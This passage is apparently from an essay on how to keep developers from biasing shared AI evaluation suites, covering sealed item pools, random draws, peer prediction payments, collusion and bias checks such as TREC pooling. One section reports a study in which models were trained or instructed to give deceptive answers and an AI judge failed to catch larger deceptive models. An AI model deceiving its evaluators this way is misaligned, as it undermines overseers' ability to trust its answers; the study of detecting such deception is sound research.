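- A person nominated by everybody else wins.

Tamura and Ohseto (2014), in *Impartial nomination correspondences*, also summarise the result that a rule that ignores who cast each vote can be impartial only if it always gives the prize to the same person. They respond to these limits with a rule that can name more than one winner.

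These theorems concern single nominations, whereas a suite yields hundreds of results, so they don't prove that a fair ranking of AI systems is impossible. But much as in the result about anonymous votes, an organiser can't stop developers from influencing their own systems' scores unless it records who submitted each item.

Randomness helps to some extent. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) studied groups in which people can support as many others as they like. According to *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (2014), it found that an impartial rule without randomness can choose a winner who has almost no support compared with the most popular person.

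*Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013) describes their alternative, which is to divide people at random into two groups and give the prize to the member of the second group with the most support from the first. The most popular person lands in the second group half the time, and on average half of that person's supporters are then in the first. The winner's expected support is therefore at least a quarter of the maximum.

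Later work improved on that guarantee in some settings and extended it to others. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (Cembrano, Klimm and Merino, 2024) allows nominations to have different weights, which makes them more like test scores, and limits which sets of people can win together. Its general rule again guarantees a quarter of the best possible total. A comparable guarantee would be weak for an AI ranking, because if the best system passed 80% of other developers' items, the winner could be one that passed only 20%.

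An organiser could still borrow the random division. With four developers, it could randomly split them into pairs each quarter and rank each pair only on the other pair's items. No developer could then affect its own system's place that quarter. But the organiser would get two rankings of two systems instead of one ranking of all four, and any two systems would be ranked against each other in only a third of the quarters on average. If it later combined the results into a league table, developers would again have a reason to help one rival beat another.

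### Random draws from a declared pool

An organiser can reduce a contributor's control by asking for more items than the suite needs and drawing from them at random. In the first example, the contributor's model passes 850 of its 1,000 internal items. If the contributor submits all 1,000 and the organiser draws 100 at random, the contributor can't choose the 100 that suit it. Its model will pass about 85 of the items drawn, with a standard error of about three.

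Courts face a similar choice when thousands of people sue the same company. They often try a few *bellwether* cases first to learn what the rest may be worth. Some judges let each side choose these cases, while others draw them at random. Cohen and colleagues cite a study of litigation over the painkiller Vioxx, in which the plaintiffs' choices differed significantly from a random selection, but the defendants' did not. This was only one litigation, but it shows that a party allowed to choose may pick unrepresentative cases.

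The cases in such a litigation exist before anyone chooses among them, whereas a contributor to an AI suite can create its pool of items to suit its own model. If it tests its model on about 1,180 items and declares only the 1,000 that the model passes, every item the organiser draws will be one the model has already passed. A random draw of 100 items is then as biased as if the contributor had chosen them itself.

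A random draw therefore prevents selection only if the contributor fixed the pool before testing systems on it. Otherwise, the contributor can still select items but has to screen more of them. In the ranking example, 35% of the items are passed by A alone, so A's developer needs to screen about 290 items to find 100 that suit it, but about 2,900 to fill a pool of 1,000. The extra work could matter if experts write each item by hand, but it matters much less if a language model can generate thousands.

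When the contributor has built the pool honestly, its knowledge can make the draw more accurate. In another procedure that Cohen and colleagues analyse, one informed person sorts the pool into groups of equal size, and the organiser draws one item at random from each. No matter how the person sorts the items, the expected average of the sample equals the average of the pool. If the contributor divided its 1,000 items into 100 groups of ten, keeping passes and failures apart, its model would pass every item in 85 groups and fail every item in the other 15, so the sample's pass rate would match the pool's exactly.

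A contributor might not want that accuracy if its model's true pass rate is just below the pass mark. The model would then need some luck to earn the certificate, so the contributor would prefer to mix passes and failures within each group, though it still couldn't raise the expected score.

### Sealing the pool before the test

A contributor can show that it fixed its pool early by sending the organiser a cryptographic hash of the files, which is a short code calculated from their contents. Almost any change to the files produces a different code, so the organiser can later check that the items haven't changed without having seen them at the start. Contributors may prefer this to handing over the items months in advance.

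A seal proves that the items existed by a given date, but not that nobody had already tried them on a model. Sealing is useful mainly if it happens before the tested model is finished. Suppose contributors seal their pools in January for models they finish in June. They can still select items using their January models, but only part of the advantage will remain in June. Even a third of it can be a big lead, so sealing the items one model version ahead may not be enough.

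The organiser also has to limit each contributor to one sealed pool. Suppose a developer seals ten pools of 100 random items, later tests its finished model on all of them and opens only the one with the highest score. If the model's true pass rate is 85%, that score will average about 90%, without the developer tampering with any items or seals.

Even if a developer contributes an honest pool, it could train its own system on the items, because 1,000 items is a small training set. Leaving a developer's items out of its own system's score would deal with this. In a ranking, however, the developer could still have filled the pool, before sealing it, with items its rivals fail.

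### Items that a contributor withdraws

Contributors will sometimes have good reasons to withdraw an item after sealing it, for example if it reveals a security flaw. The organiser then has to decide whether to allow a replacement.

*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) analyses two opposed parties who register evidence before they know the results. Each party can later withhold anything it registered, but a withheld item loses its weight, and the party can't move that weight to another item. The reader averages whatever the parties release.

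In the running example, their model gives surprisingly accurate scores. Suppose each developer registers a random half of the 1,000 items, then learns how both systems did. A's developer releases only the 175 of its items that A alone passes. B's developer releases the 75 that B alone passes and the 250 on which the systems do equally well, because a tie reduces A's average lead. The suite then contains 500 items, on which A scores 70% and B scores 50%, exactly their true pass rates.

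If the developers could replace the items they withheld, each could fill its 500 places with items that only its own system passes, and the systems would tie at 50%. The result holds in the original version because a developer can't use one rare favourable item to fill the place of many unfavourable ones.

This suggests that a ranking should not replace withdrawn items, though a few replacements may do little harm. In one version of Cao and Sun's model, the loss grows with the square of the share of weight that parties can reassign, at least while that share is small. If that held for a suite, letting parties reassign 2% of the weight would reduce accuracy by about four times as much as letting them reassign 1%.

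The result depends on the developers having opposite interests and equal shares, and on their pools coming from the same population of items. If A and B each only had to reach a pass mark, A's developer would release the items A passes and B's developer would release the items B passes, so both scores would be too high. A certifier should choose which registered items to use, and should count a withdrawn item as a failure unless an independent person accepts the reason for withdrawing it.

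### Item generators and quotas by topic

A contributor can supply a program that generates items instead of a fixed list. For example, the program might build simulated company networks, each with different files, users and passwords. After receiving the final models, the organiser runs the program with random settings, as in VNN-COMP, so nobody could have tested a model on those exact items.

A generator limits selection among individual items but not among kinds of item. A's developer can write 20 generators, test them, and submit the ones that give A the largest lead. The choice of kinds can matter a lot, as in the experiment that could put either the Llama or the Qwen models ahead. The developer can also train A on unlimited practice items from its own generator.

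Organisers can use topic quotas to limit developers' choice of which kinds of items to submit. Suppose systems A and B are equally good overall, but A passes 70% of coding items and 50% of office tasks, while B does the reverse. If A's developer submits 100 randomly chosen coding items, A would lead by 20 points on them on average, even though the developer tested none of them. If the organiser requires 50 items of each kind, the expected lead disappears.

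The organiser should set the quotas before contributors send anything, for the same reason that it should draw from a pool fixed in advance. If developers see the candidate items first, they will argue for the mix that suits them. Each quota should also cover a narrow topic, which leaves developers less room to avoid their models' weaknesses. If A is weak in older programming languages, its developer could fill a quota of 50 coding items with Python tasks. The organiser could respond by setting a separate quota for each language.

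That process can't continue indefinitely. With 100 items per contributor and 50 topics, each contributor supplies only two items per topic, and small choices about wording or file format may matter more than the topic. Developers can still make those choices in their own favour, even with sealed pools and random draws.

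## Paying developers for truthful reports on items

When a developer strikes a rival's item, the organiser can't tell whether the item is faulty or the developer's system fails it. The organiser could instead ask several developers what they think of each item and pay them for honest answers. Since nobody knows the right answers in advance, it would use *peer prediction*, which pays each person according to how their report relates to other people's reports.

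### What developers could report

An organiser might want to know whether an item tests what the suite is supposed to measure (its validity), whether its answer key is right, and how hard it is. Difficulty is the least necessary to ask about, because the organiser can measure it by running the systems. An expert can check some answer keys, such as the solution to an equation, but others depend on judgement, for instance about whether an agent's reply was deceptive. Validity nearly always depends on judgement, so reports on it are the best candidate for payment.

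Even if every report were honest, developers could still submit items selectively. Honest reports would help the organiser remove faulty items, including those with wrong answer keys, which caused most of the self-bias Yuan and colleagues measured. But if A's developer submits 100 sensible items that only A passes, an honest rival has to call them all valid. Paying for reports also wouldn't reveal how many items a contributor discarded, because peer prediction compares what different people know about the same thing, and only the contributor knows that number.

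### Scoring one report against another

The simplest scheme would pay reviewers whenever they agree. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, use product reviews to show why this fails. In their example, half the products are good, and buyers like a good product 85% of the time and a bad one 45% of the time. A buyer who disliked a product still thinks the next buyer has a 54% chance of liking it, so if she is paid for agreeing with the next buyer, she will say she liked it.

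Their solution is to pay each reviewer for the prediction that her report implies. She reports only her own opinion, $a_i$. The organiser calculates how likely each possible report from a second reviewer has become, then looks at what the second reviewer actually reported, $a_r$. One version of the payment is

$$\tau_i = \ln g(a_r \mid a_i)$$

where $g(a_r \mid a_i)$ is the probability of the second report given the first. This is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that people get the highest expected score when the organiser uses the probabilities they really believe.

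If the buyer says she disliked the product, the organiser estimates a 54% chance that the next buyer will like it, and her expected score is −0.69. If she lies, the organiser uses 71%, which she knows is too high, and her expected score falls to −0.75. Honesty is therefore her best choice as long as she expects the next buyer to be honest. The organiser can add a constant to make the payments positive without changing the incentive.

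To use this method for test items, the organiser would need to know roughly how many items are valid and how often reviewers judge them correctly. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating such numbers from past ratings, but a new AI suite has none, and quarterly updates could soon make old ratings misleading. The reviewers also have to accept the organiser's numbers, because a developer that thinks most of its rivals' items are bad may expect to earn more by distorting its reports.

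### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, a researcher at MIT, proposed a method in 2004 that doesn't require the organiser to know these probabilities. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Someone who answers *k* receives

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha\sum_m \bar{x}_m \ln\frac{y_m}{\bar{x}_m}$$

Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who gave answer *k*, $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, $y_m$ is this person's prediction for answer *m*, and $\alpha$ is a positive weight. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If 40% of reviewers call an item invalid and the mean prediction was 25%, each of those reviewers gets $\ln(0.40/0.25)$, or about 0.47, from this term. The second term rewards accurate predictions.

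Honest reports earn more because reviewers' own judgements affect what they expect others to say. Suppose 70% of items are valid and each reviewer judges 90% of them correctly. A reviewer who finds an item invalid expects about 74% of the others to agree, while one who finds it valid expects only 14% to call it invalid. Each reviewer therefore expects the group to underestimate how common their own opinion is.

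*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) points out that Prelec's guarantee requires the number of people judging each item to grow without limit. Four or five developers are far too few. A later version of Prelec's method works for small groups, but people can earn the maximum by all giving the same answer without looking at the item.

### Paying for agreement beyond chance

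Dasgupta and Ghosh's own rule needs only a yes-or-no answer about each item. Each reviewer must judge several items so that the organiser can work out how often two reviewers would agree by chance.

Let $X_{ij}$ be 1 if reviewer *i* calls item *j* valid and 0 if not. The organiser picks another reviewer of the same item, *r*, for comparison. The payment to reviewer *i* for item *j* is

$$R_{ij} = A_{ij} - B_{ij}$$

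$$A_{ij} = X_{ij}X_{rj} + (1-X_{ij})(1-X_{rj})$$

$$B_{ij} = \bar{X}_i\bar{X}_r + (1-\bar{X}_i)(1-\bar{X}_r)$$

The first part, $A_{ij}$, is 1 if the two reviewers agree about the item and 0 if they don't. The second part, $B_{ij}$, estimates how often they would agree if their answers were unrelated. It is calculated from $\bar{X}_i$ and $\bar{X}_r$, the shares of "valid" answers that the two reviewers gave on non-overlapping sets of other items. The organiser multiplies the total by a *payment unit*, such as $100.

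In the simplest version, each set contains one item. A reviewer gains one unit if her answer on a shared item matches the other reviewer's, and loses one if her answer on a second item matches the other reviewer's answer on a third.

If 70% of items are valid and judgements are 90% accurate, two honest reviewers agree on 82% of items. Each calls 66% of items valid, so their answers on unrelated items match $0.66^2 + 0.34^2$, or about 55%, of the time. Each earns the difference, an average of 0.269 units per item. A reviewer who always answers "valid" matches an honest one 66% of the time on both the same item and unrelated items, and so earns nothing on average.

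The next table shows what a reviewer can expect after judging an item if the other reviewer is honest. It assumes that each item serves once as the shared item and once as the comparison.

| Reviewer's judgement | Report | Chance of a match on the same item | Chance of a match on different items | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Valid | 86.4% | 66% | 0.204 |
| Valid | Invalid | 13.6% | 34% | −0.204 |
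| Invalid | Invalid | 73.5% | 34% | 0.395 |
| Invalid | Valid | 26.5% | 66% | −0.395 |

A reviewer who judges an item valid but reports it as invalid loses 0.407 units of payment. The opposite lie costs 0.791 units, because "invalid" is the rarer answer and a match on it is better evidence that both reviewers examined the item.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that it is an equilibrium for all reviewers to work hard and tell the truth, and that no other equilibrium pays any of them more. This holds even if some reviewers are more accurate than others. But the proof assumes that reviewers don't know whose reports the organiser will compare with theirs, so they can't collude. That assumption is reasonable for thousands of anonymous workers on a website, but not for four companies that meet regularly.

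### More answers or fewer items

The same rule can fail if there are more than two possible answers. Suppose developers rate difficulty from one to five. If one gives an item a two and another gives it a three, they nearly agree, but the rule counts this as a complete mismatch. Developers could earn more by reporting neighbouring grades as a single grade.

In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) looked for this problem in 325,523 grades that students gave one another in 17 online courses. The condition that makes the simple rule safe held for about a third of questions with three possible grades, and for none with more. They instead count two answers as a match if that pair occurs more often than chance would predict, so a two and a three would usually earn the payment. Under this rule, no combination of strategies pays more than honesty,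 and answering without looking at the item pays strictly less. Some strategies that don't distinguish between neighbouring grades may still pay the same.

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, offers a stronger guarantee with few items. The organiser splits the items into two halves and counts how often each pair of answers occurs in each half. Suppose two developers review 20 items, with these results:

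$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the first half, the developers agreed that five items were valid and three were invalid, and they disagreed about two. The payment is the product of the two determinants, $14 \times 20 = 280$, which the organiser can scale to any sum of money. If either developer always gave the same answer, each table would have a row or column of zeros, so both determinants and the payment would be zero.

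Under this rule, no strategy has a higher expected payment than honesty, whatever the other reviewers do. The rule needs only four items for yes-or-no questions. But Kong assumes that reviewers don't communicate and that each follows the same strategy on every item, which is plausible if all the items look alike to them. A developer that can run the items on its own system can tell them apart, so it could answer honestly about 97 items and lie about the three it wants removed.

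### Developers' stake in the outcome

All these methods assume that reviewers care about their reports only because of the payment. Shnayder and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and give the example of someone their model excludes, who misreports a restaurant's quality to send it more customers. According to *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey of the field, peer prediction usually concerns things unrelated to the reviewers, such as a product or a forecast. In a shared suite, however, every item a developer reviews helps determine its own system's score or its rivals'.

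Miller and colleagues considered conflicts of interest and suggested making the payments big enough to outweigh them. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, calling a valid item invalid costs a developer 0.407 units. If the lie is worth *v* to the developer, honesty pays only if

$$0.407 \times \text{payment unit} > v$$

so the unit has to be more than about 2.5 times *v*. That multiple rises quickly if reviewers are less accurate or if most of the items are valid.

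| Share of items that are valid | Reviewers' accuracy | Cost of calling a valid item invalid, in units | Smallest unit that outweighs the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 0.407 | 2.5 times *v* |
| 70% | 75% | 0.175 | 5.7 times *v* |
| 95% | 90% | 0.071 | 14 times *v* |

The last row shows a problem for a well-run suite. If the organiser has already removed most of the bad items, reviewers nearly always expect one another to answer "valid", and the rule treats most of their agreement as chance. The organiser therefore has to pay more to protect a better suite from false objections.

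The stakes can also be very large. Suppose a certificate is worth $100 million, the pass mark is 88%, and one developer's objection is enough to remove an item. System B passes 350 of 400 items, or 87.5%. If B's developer lies to get three of the failed items removed, B passes 350 of 397, or 88.2%, and earns the certificate. Three lies cost the developer 1.22 units, so the unit would have to exceed $82 million to deter them. An honest reviewer would then earn $22 million per item on average.

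The organiser wouldn't necessarily have to provide this money. Miller and colleagues show that with three or more reviewers, each can fund another's payment without affecting anyone's incentives. But honest reviewers would still disagree on 18% of items, and at $82 million per disagreement, bad luck could bankrupt a small developer.

Requiring a majority of three reviewers to reject an item would reduce the payment needed. If the other two reviewers are honest and 90% accurate, they split on 18% of items, and the third reviewer's vote matters only on those. A lie is then worth 18% as much as it would be if that reviewer decided alone, so the payment unit has to be only about 0.44 times the value of removing the item.

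### Reviewers who coordinate

Suppose the developers of A and B review a batch of items, a third of which come from C's developer. They ignore the content, call all of C's items invalid and call the rest valid. They agree on every item, while their answers on two randomly chosen items match about 56% of the time, so each earns about 0.444 units per item, compared with 0.269 for honest work. The payment scheme would reward them for keeping a rival's items out of the suite.

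Developers might not need to discuss this, because each only has to expect the other to do it. Hiding contributors' names would make it harder, but developers may recognise a rival's file formats or writing style.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that the problem is general. Their example is students who grade one another's essays and can coordinate on something easy to see, such as length. Any scheme that relies only on the reviewers' reports and doesn't require the organiser to know the probabilities in advance will, in some situations, pay every reviewer more for reporting the easy signal than for doing the work. This is because the scheme can't distinguish agreement about an essay's quality from agreement about its length.

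Experiments have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which people reported truthfully and one in which they settled on matching but uninformative answers.

Organisers can design payments to resist some collusion. In simulations with five to 25 reviewers, *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) found that resisting collusion added almost nothing to the cost as long as less than a third of the reviewers colluded. If more than half collude, they can choose their reports to make lying profitable, whatever the honest reviewers report. If only the three founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI reviewed items, any two of them would be a majority and could do this.

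A reviewer might also be purely hostile and ignore the payments altogether. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) analyses this case for people who submit trained classifiers, using a rule like that of Shnayder and colleagues. If a share $\gamma$ of participants is hostile, the others still do best by being truthful when

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} > \frac{1-\alpha^*-\beta^*}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

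where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the honest participants' error rates on the two kinds of case, and $\alpha^*$ and $\beta^*$ are the lowest rates anyone could achieve. If honest participants are wrong 10% of the time on both kinds and the best possible rate is 5%, the rule tolerates up to 47% hostile participants. That would cover one hostile developer out of four, but not two. The result also protects only the honest participants' incentives. The hostile ones still submit false reports, and the organiser has to decide what to do with them.

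### Reviewers without a stake

An organiser can avoid most of these problems by paying people who don't care which system wins. If reviewing an item takes $100 worth of work, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule makes honest effort worthwhile with a payment unit of just over $372, since $372 \times 0.269$ is about 100. This is far less than the $82 million in the earlier example.

Miller and colleagues also suggest excluding reviewers who have a conflict of interest. In a shared suite, that would exclude every developer whose systems are tested, because every item counts towards its score or a rival's. A developer could still review items for a suite that doesn't test its systems, though it might favour a partner or help another developer in the hope of getting help in return.

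A few neutral reviewers could improve everyone's incentives. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if each item has even a small chance of going to a trusted reviewer who is honest and right more than half the time, everyone making an effort and reporting truthfully is essentially the only equilibrium. The organiser doesn't need to know who the trusted reviewers are. This would discourage developers from all giving the same lazy answer, but the result, like the rest of the theory, assumes developers have no outside stake.

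### Occasional checks by a trusted expert

If the organiser has trusted experts, it may not need peer prediction. Gao and colleagues propose checking a random share of the reports against an expert's opinion. Reviewers earn more for agreeing with the expert on the checked items and receive a fixed payment for the rest. Their pay doesn't depend on what other reviewers say, so they gain nothing by coordinating.

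Let *p* be the share of items checked, *c* the cost of reviewing an item properly, and *G* how much more a careful reviewer earns than a careless one when an expert checks the item. Honest work is worthwhile if

$$p\,G > c$$

Suppose the expert is also right 90% of the time, the organiser scores the checked items with a version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, and the payment unit is $3,720. A careful reviewer then earns about $1,000 more per checked item, so checking one item in ten is enough to justify $100 of work per item.

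Gao and colleagues prove that, for every suitable peer prediction method they knew of, using it on the unchecked items means the organiser needs more checks than if it paid a fixed amount for those items. Peer prediction pays lazy reviewers for agreeing with one another, so the checks have to outweigh that extra reward. With a fixed payment, the checks only have to give each reviewer an individual incentive to report truthfully.

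Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as very wasteful at the scale needed, but the two papers count different costs. Gao and colleagues count only the checks and treat the rewards as free, as grades or points are for a teacher. They mention that such a system had worked well for three years in a large university class. The organiser of a shared AI evaluation suite would have to pay the rewards in money, but would have only hundreds of items to check, rather than the huge volumes common in online crowdsourcing.

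Random checks don't remove a developer's stake in the outcome, so the fine for a wrong report has to outweigh the gain from lying. In the running example, a reviewer who judges an item valid is right about 95% of the time, so reporting that item as invalid raises the chance that the report is wrong from about 5% to 95%. If an infallible expert checks 10% of reports and the organiser fines developers for wrong ones, the lie raises the chance of a fine by about 9 percentage points. The fine would therefore have to be about 11 times what the lie is worth.

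It would be better to have the experts check every item that a developer wants to remove and decide whether it stays. A false objection then succeeds only if the expert also makes a mistake. If 95% of the items are valid, an honest reviewer with 90% accuracy would object to about 14% of them, or 56 in a suite of 400. The experts' workload is manageable if several reviewers object to many of the same items.

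This approach misses faulty items that nobody objects to. If developers are judged against a pass mark, they may all be happy to keep an item that is scored too generously. So the organiser would still need to check some of the items that every developer called valid.

### Losing the right to contribute

A developer that gives false reports could also lose its right to submit items. This could be a severe penalty, since its system would then be tested only on items written by others. Miller and colleagues suggest a similar threat for reviewers who refuse to pay what they owe, and also suggest collecting deposits from reviewers. The organiser of an AI evaluation suite could likewise collect a deposit from each developer at the start of the year.

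The difficulty is distinguishing lies from mistakes. An honest developer with 90% accuracy would be wrong on about 10 of 100 checked reports, with a standard deviation of three. Lying about 20 items it had judged valid would raise the expected number of errors to about 28, which the organiser would almost certainly notice. But in the earlier example, B's developer needed only three lies to earn a $100 million certificate. Those would raise the expected number to about 13, and an honest developer could easily make that many errors by chance.

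The organiser should base any exclusion on expert checks, not on how often a developer agrees with its rivals. Otherwise, established developers could get a newcomer excluded by coordinating their reports against it. The organiser would also lose the excluded developer's knowledge of its own model's failures.

### Peer prediction for language models

Researchers have used peer prediction to evaluate AI models, but not to judge test items. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used peer prediction to score models' answers without an answer key.

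Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after seeing another model's answer. The second model earns a score for how much its answer helped. If $A_s$ is the answer that earns the score, $A_t$ the answer to predict, and $\Pr_j$ the probability that expert *j* assigns, the score is

$$\ln \Pr_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln \Pr_j(A_t)$$

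If the expert first gives an answer a 20% chance, then a 50% chance after seeing the other model's answer, the score is $\ln(0.5/0.2)$, or about 0.92. The method adds these scores over all pairs of models and all experts. The idea is that an honest, informative answer helps predict other answers, including other models' mistakes.

The team used 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, law and medicine. In one experiment, they trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, but using it this way worked better than having a seven-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

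In another experiment, researchers told some copies of a model to deceive and others to be honest, then tested whether they could use the scores to tell the two groups apart. An ordinary AI judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were five to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the expert's size, and it generally resisted deception better as the size gap grew.

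Qiu and colleagues also prove that honest answers form an equilibrium that rewards every participant at least as much as any other equilibrium. The basic proof assumes that all the models share prior beliefs about likely answers. A second theorem allows their beliefs to differ but requires many participants and experts drawn from the same population. The proofs cover a model that deceives on its own. The team offers only initial results on collusion and says it needs further research.

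Researchers chose the questions in these experiments, but developers choose them in a shared suite. A contributor could still submit only questions that its own model answers well, and would gain an advantage even if the scoring were honest. The deceptive models were also following an instruction or earlier training, and had no certificate or market to win. A developer would lie only when it benefited from lying, which is harder to detect than deception on every question.

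The method could still help an organiser who doesn't trust a contributor's answer key for open-ended items, because it would replace the contributor's scoring rule with one the contributor didn't write. But it might introduce a new bias, because models from the same developer may share habits that make their answers easier to predict from one another. The organiser could reduce this bias by not comparing models from the same developer with each other.

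## Finding and correcting favoured items after submission

If the organiser recorded who submitted each item, it can check the scores for bias after running the suite, without asking the developers for anything.

### Estimating own-item advantage

Suppose four developers each submit 100 items. The table gives the systems' pass rates.

| System | Items from A's developer | Items from B's developer | Items from C's developer | Items from D's developer | Whole suite |
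|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 60% | 61% | 59% | 64.5% |
| B | 62% | 64% | 65% | 63% | 63.5% |
| C | 56% | 57% | 59% | 58% | 57.5% |
| D | 53% | 54% | 56% | 55% | 54.5% |

System A ranks first, but it averaged 78% on its own developer's items and 60% on the rest, a difference of 18 points. The other three systems each scored two points lower on those items than on the rest, so A's own-item advantage is 18 − (−2), or 20 points.

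In general, let $S_{hi}$ be system *h*'s pass rate on items from system *i*'s developer, and $\bar{S}_{h,-i}$ its average on everyone else's items. With *k* systems, the own-item advantage of system *i* is

$$D_i = (S_{ii}-\bar{S}_{i,-i}) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{h\neq i}(S_{hi}-\bar{S}_{h,-i})$$

Subtracting the other systems' difference allows for difficulty. If A's developer had simply submitted easy items, every system would have done better on them.

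The organiser can then recompute the ranking four times, each time removing one developer's items for every system. Without the items from A's developer, B leads A by 64% to 60%. If the organiser removes any other developer's items instead, A stays first. A's first place therefore depends on items its own developer supplied, although those may be fair items on a subject nobody else covered.

With only two systems and two contributors, the formula gives both systems the same own-item advantage, because it compares the same four pass rates for each. The organiser would know that somebody's items were slanted, but would need neutral items or a third contributor to find out whose.

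The average can also hide an attack on one rival. If A's developer picks items that lower B's pass rate by 30 points but don't affect C or D, A's own-item advantage rises by only 10 points. The organiser should therefore compare each pair of systems as well as checking the average.

### How much selection the scores can reveal

Even honest contributions will produce some own-item advantage by chance. In the simplest case, the organiser compares two systems on two groups of *n* items. If all the results are independent and every pass rate is near *p*, the standard error is

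$$\sqrt{\frac{4p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 items per group and pass rates near 60%, the estimate's standard error is 9.8 points. If there is no real advantage, the estimate will fall within about 19 points of zero 95% of the time, so only a larger estimate can be distinguished from chance. With 1,000 items per group, the threshold falls to about six points.

Applied to the earlier example, in which A and B each pass 60% of neutral items, this shows what an organiser could detect.

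| What A's developer submits | A's pass rate | B's pass rate | Own-item advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items that only A passed | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| The same items, if 70% of results repeat | 88% | 18% | 70 points |
| Random items from those A passed | 100% | 60% | 40 points |
| A mix that imitates a real 20-point lead | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| A mix that imitates a real 10-point lead | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

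Blatant selection, as in the first three rows, is easy to detect even with 100 items. The fourth row is borderline, and the fifth would usually go undetected. Yet a 10-point advantage on half the suite gives A a five-point lead over an equally good system, enough to decide a close ranking.

Having four contributors helps, because the organiser can compare each system with three others, and each developer's 100 items with the other 300. The threshold drops to about 13 points, so the 20 points in the first table would exceed it. But a developer could stay just under the threshold and still gain about three points on the whole suite. And even if all four developers are honest, there is roughly a one in ten chance that at least one will exceed the threshold and could be wrongly accused.

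The check is more sensitive when two systems tend to pass and fail the same items, as they often do, because the difference between their scores is then less noisy. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the threshold falls from 19 points to 14. Combining four quarterly rounds also halves the threshold if the developer keeps selecting items in the same way, but by then the organiser will have published four rankings or issued four sets of certificates.

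A permutation test does not assume a particular correlation. The organiser shuffles the labels that record who submitted each item, recalculates the advantage, and repeats this thousands of times to see how often chance produces a figure as large as the real one. Xu and colleagues used permutation tests with 10,000 reshuffles when they measured how much language models favoured themselves as test writers and graders.

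The comparison items can be misleading too. When Yuan and colleagues had seven models take tests that the same models had written, some did worse than expected on nearly every test. The team traced this to contamination, as those models had probably seen the human-written benchmark used as the baseline, so their scores on it were too high. Similarly, if A's developer had trained on leaked items from its rivals, A's advantage on its own items would look too small.

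### Pooled judgments at TREC

Search engine researchers have decades of experience with tests that competitors help create. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation that began in 1992, gives participants a set of search topics and a large collection of documents. Nobody can read half a million documents for every topic, so the organisers *pool* the results. They typically take the top 100 documents from each of many submissions and ask human assessors to judge only those. Every other document counts as irrelevant. A system that didn't contribute to the pool can therefore lose credit for relevant documents that no contributor found.

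In 1998 the computer scientist Justin Zobel proposed a way to measure this loss. For each submission, he removed the relevant documents that it alone had added to the pool, then rescored the submission. The drop in score shows how much worse the system would have done if it had not contributed to the pool.

The drops were small. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) reports that Zobel found an average change of 0.5% for TREC-5 and 2.2% for TREC-3. A stricter version of the test, which removes everything that only one research group contributed, gave 0.8% for TREC-8's main collection and 1.1% for a TREC-9 collection of web pages. Replacing the human assessors can change scores by about as much, so researchers considered these collections safe to reuse. The average changes were larger, at 6.3% and 8.0%, for two collections for searching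 across languages. NIST, the US standards agency that runs TREC, adds in a summary of Zobel's work that the relevant documents missing from the pools were spread roughly evenly across systems, though a few topics accounted for many of them.

TREC's contributors had much less control than a contributor to an AI suite. They submitted their systems' search results without seeing how rivals' systems had done, and independent assessors decided which documents were relevant. The pools were also large and varied. TREC-8 pooled 71 of the 129 submissions it received from 41 participants. The small drops are therefore encouraging about shared tests in general, but they provide little evidence about four developers who pick items after checking the results.

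Zobel's test can miss a bias that the contributors share. Buckley and colleagues found this with a collection of about a million news articles, which TREC built from 50 submissions in 2005. One submission, from the company Sabir Research, was only slightly better than the median, but 405 of the 2,750 documents it added to the pool were relevant documents that no other group had found. Without them, its score would have fallen by 23%, while the next-largest drop was 12%.

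Most of the other systems favoured documents containing the words in a topic's title. Sabir's system used words from documents that assessors had judged relevant to the same topics in an earlier collection, so it found relevant articles that didn't contain the title words. If Sabir hadn't taken part, those articles would have counted as irrelevant, and Zobel's test would have given much less warning.

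The problem was probably worse in two collections of 25 million web pages. Nearly all the contributors relied on title words, and a typical title word appeared in almost 90% of the documents judged relevant. Yet the average drop in the 2005 collection was only 3.9%. Buckley and colleagues concluded that these collections were fine for comparing systems that emphasise title words, but could be unfair to others.

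An AI suite could fail in the same way. If four developers submit only items that every leading system passes, no system has an own-item advantage, and removing any developer's items leaves the ranking unchanged. The suite would pass both checks even though it was far too easy.

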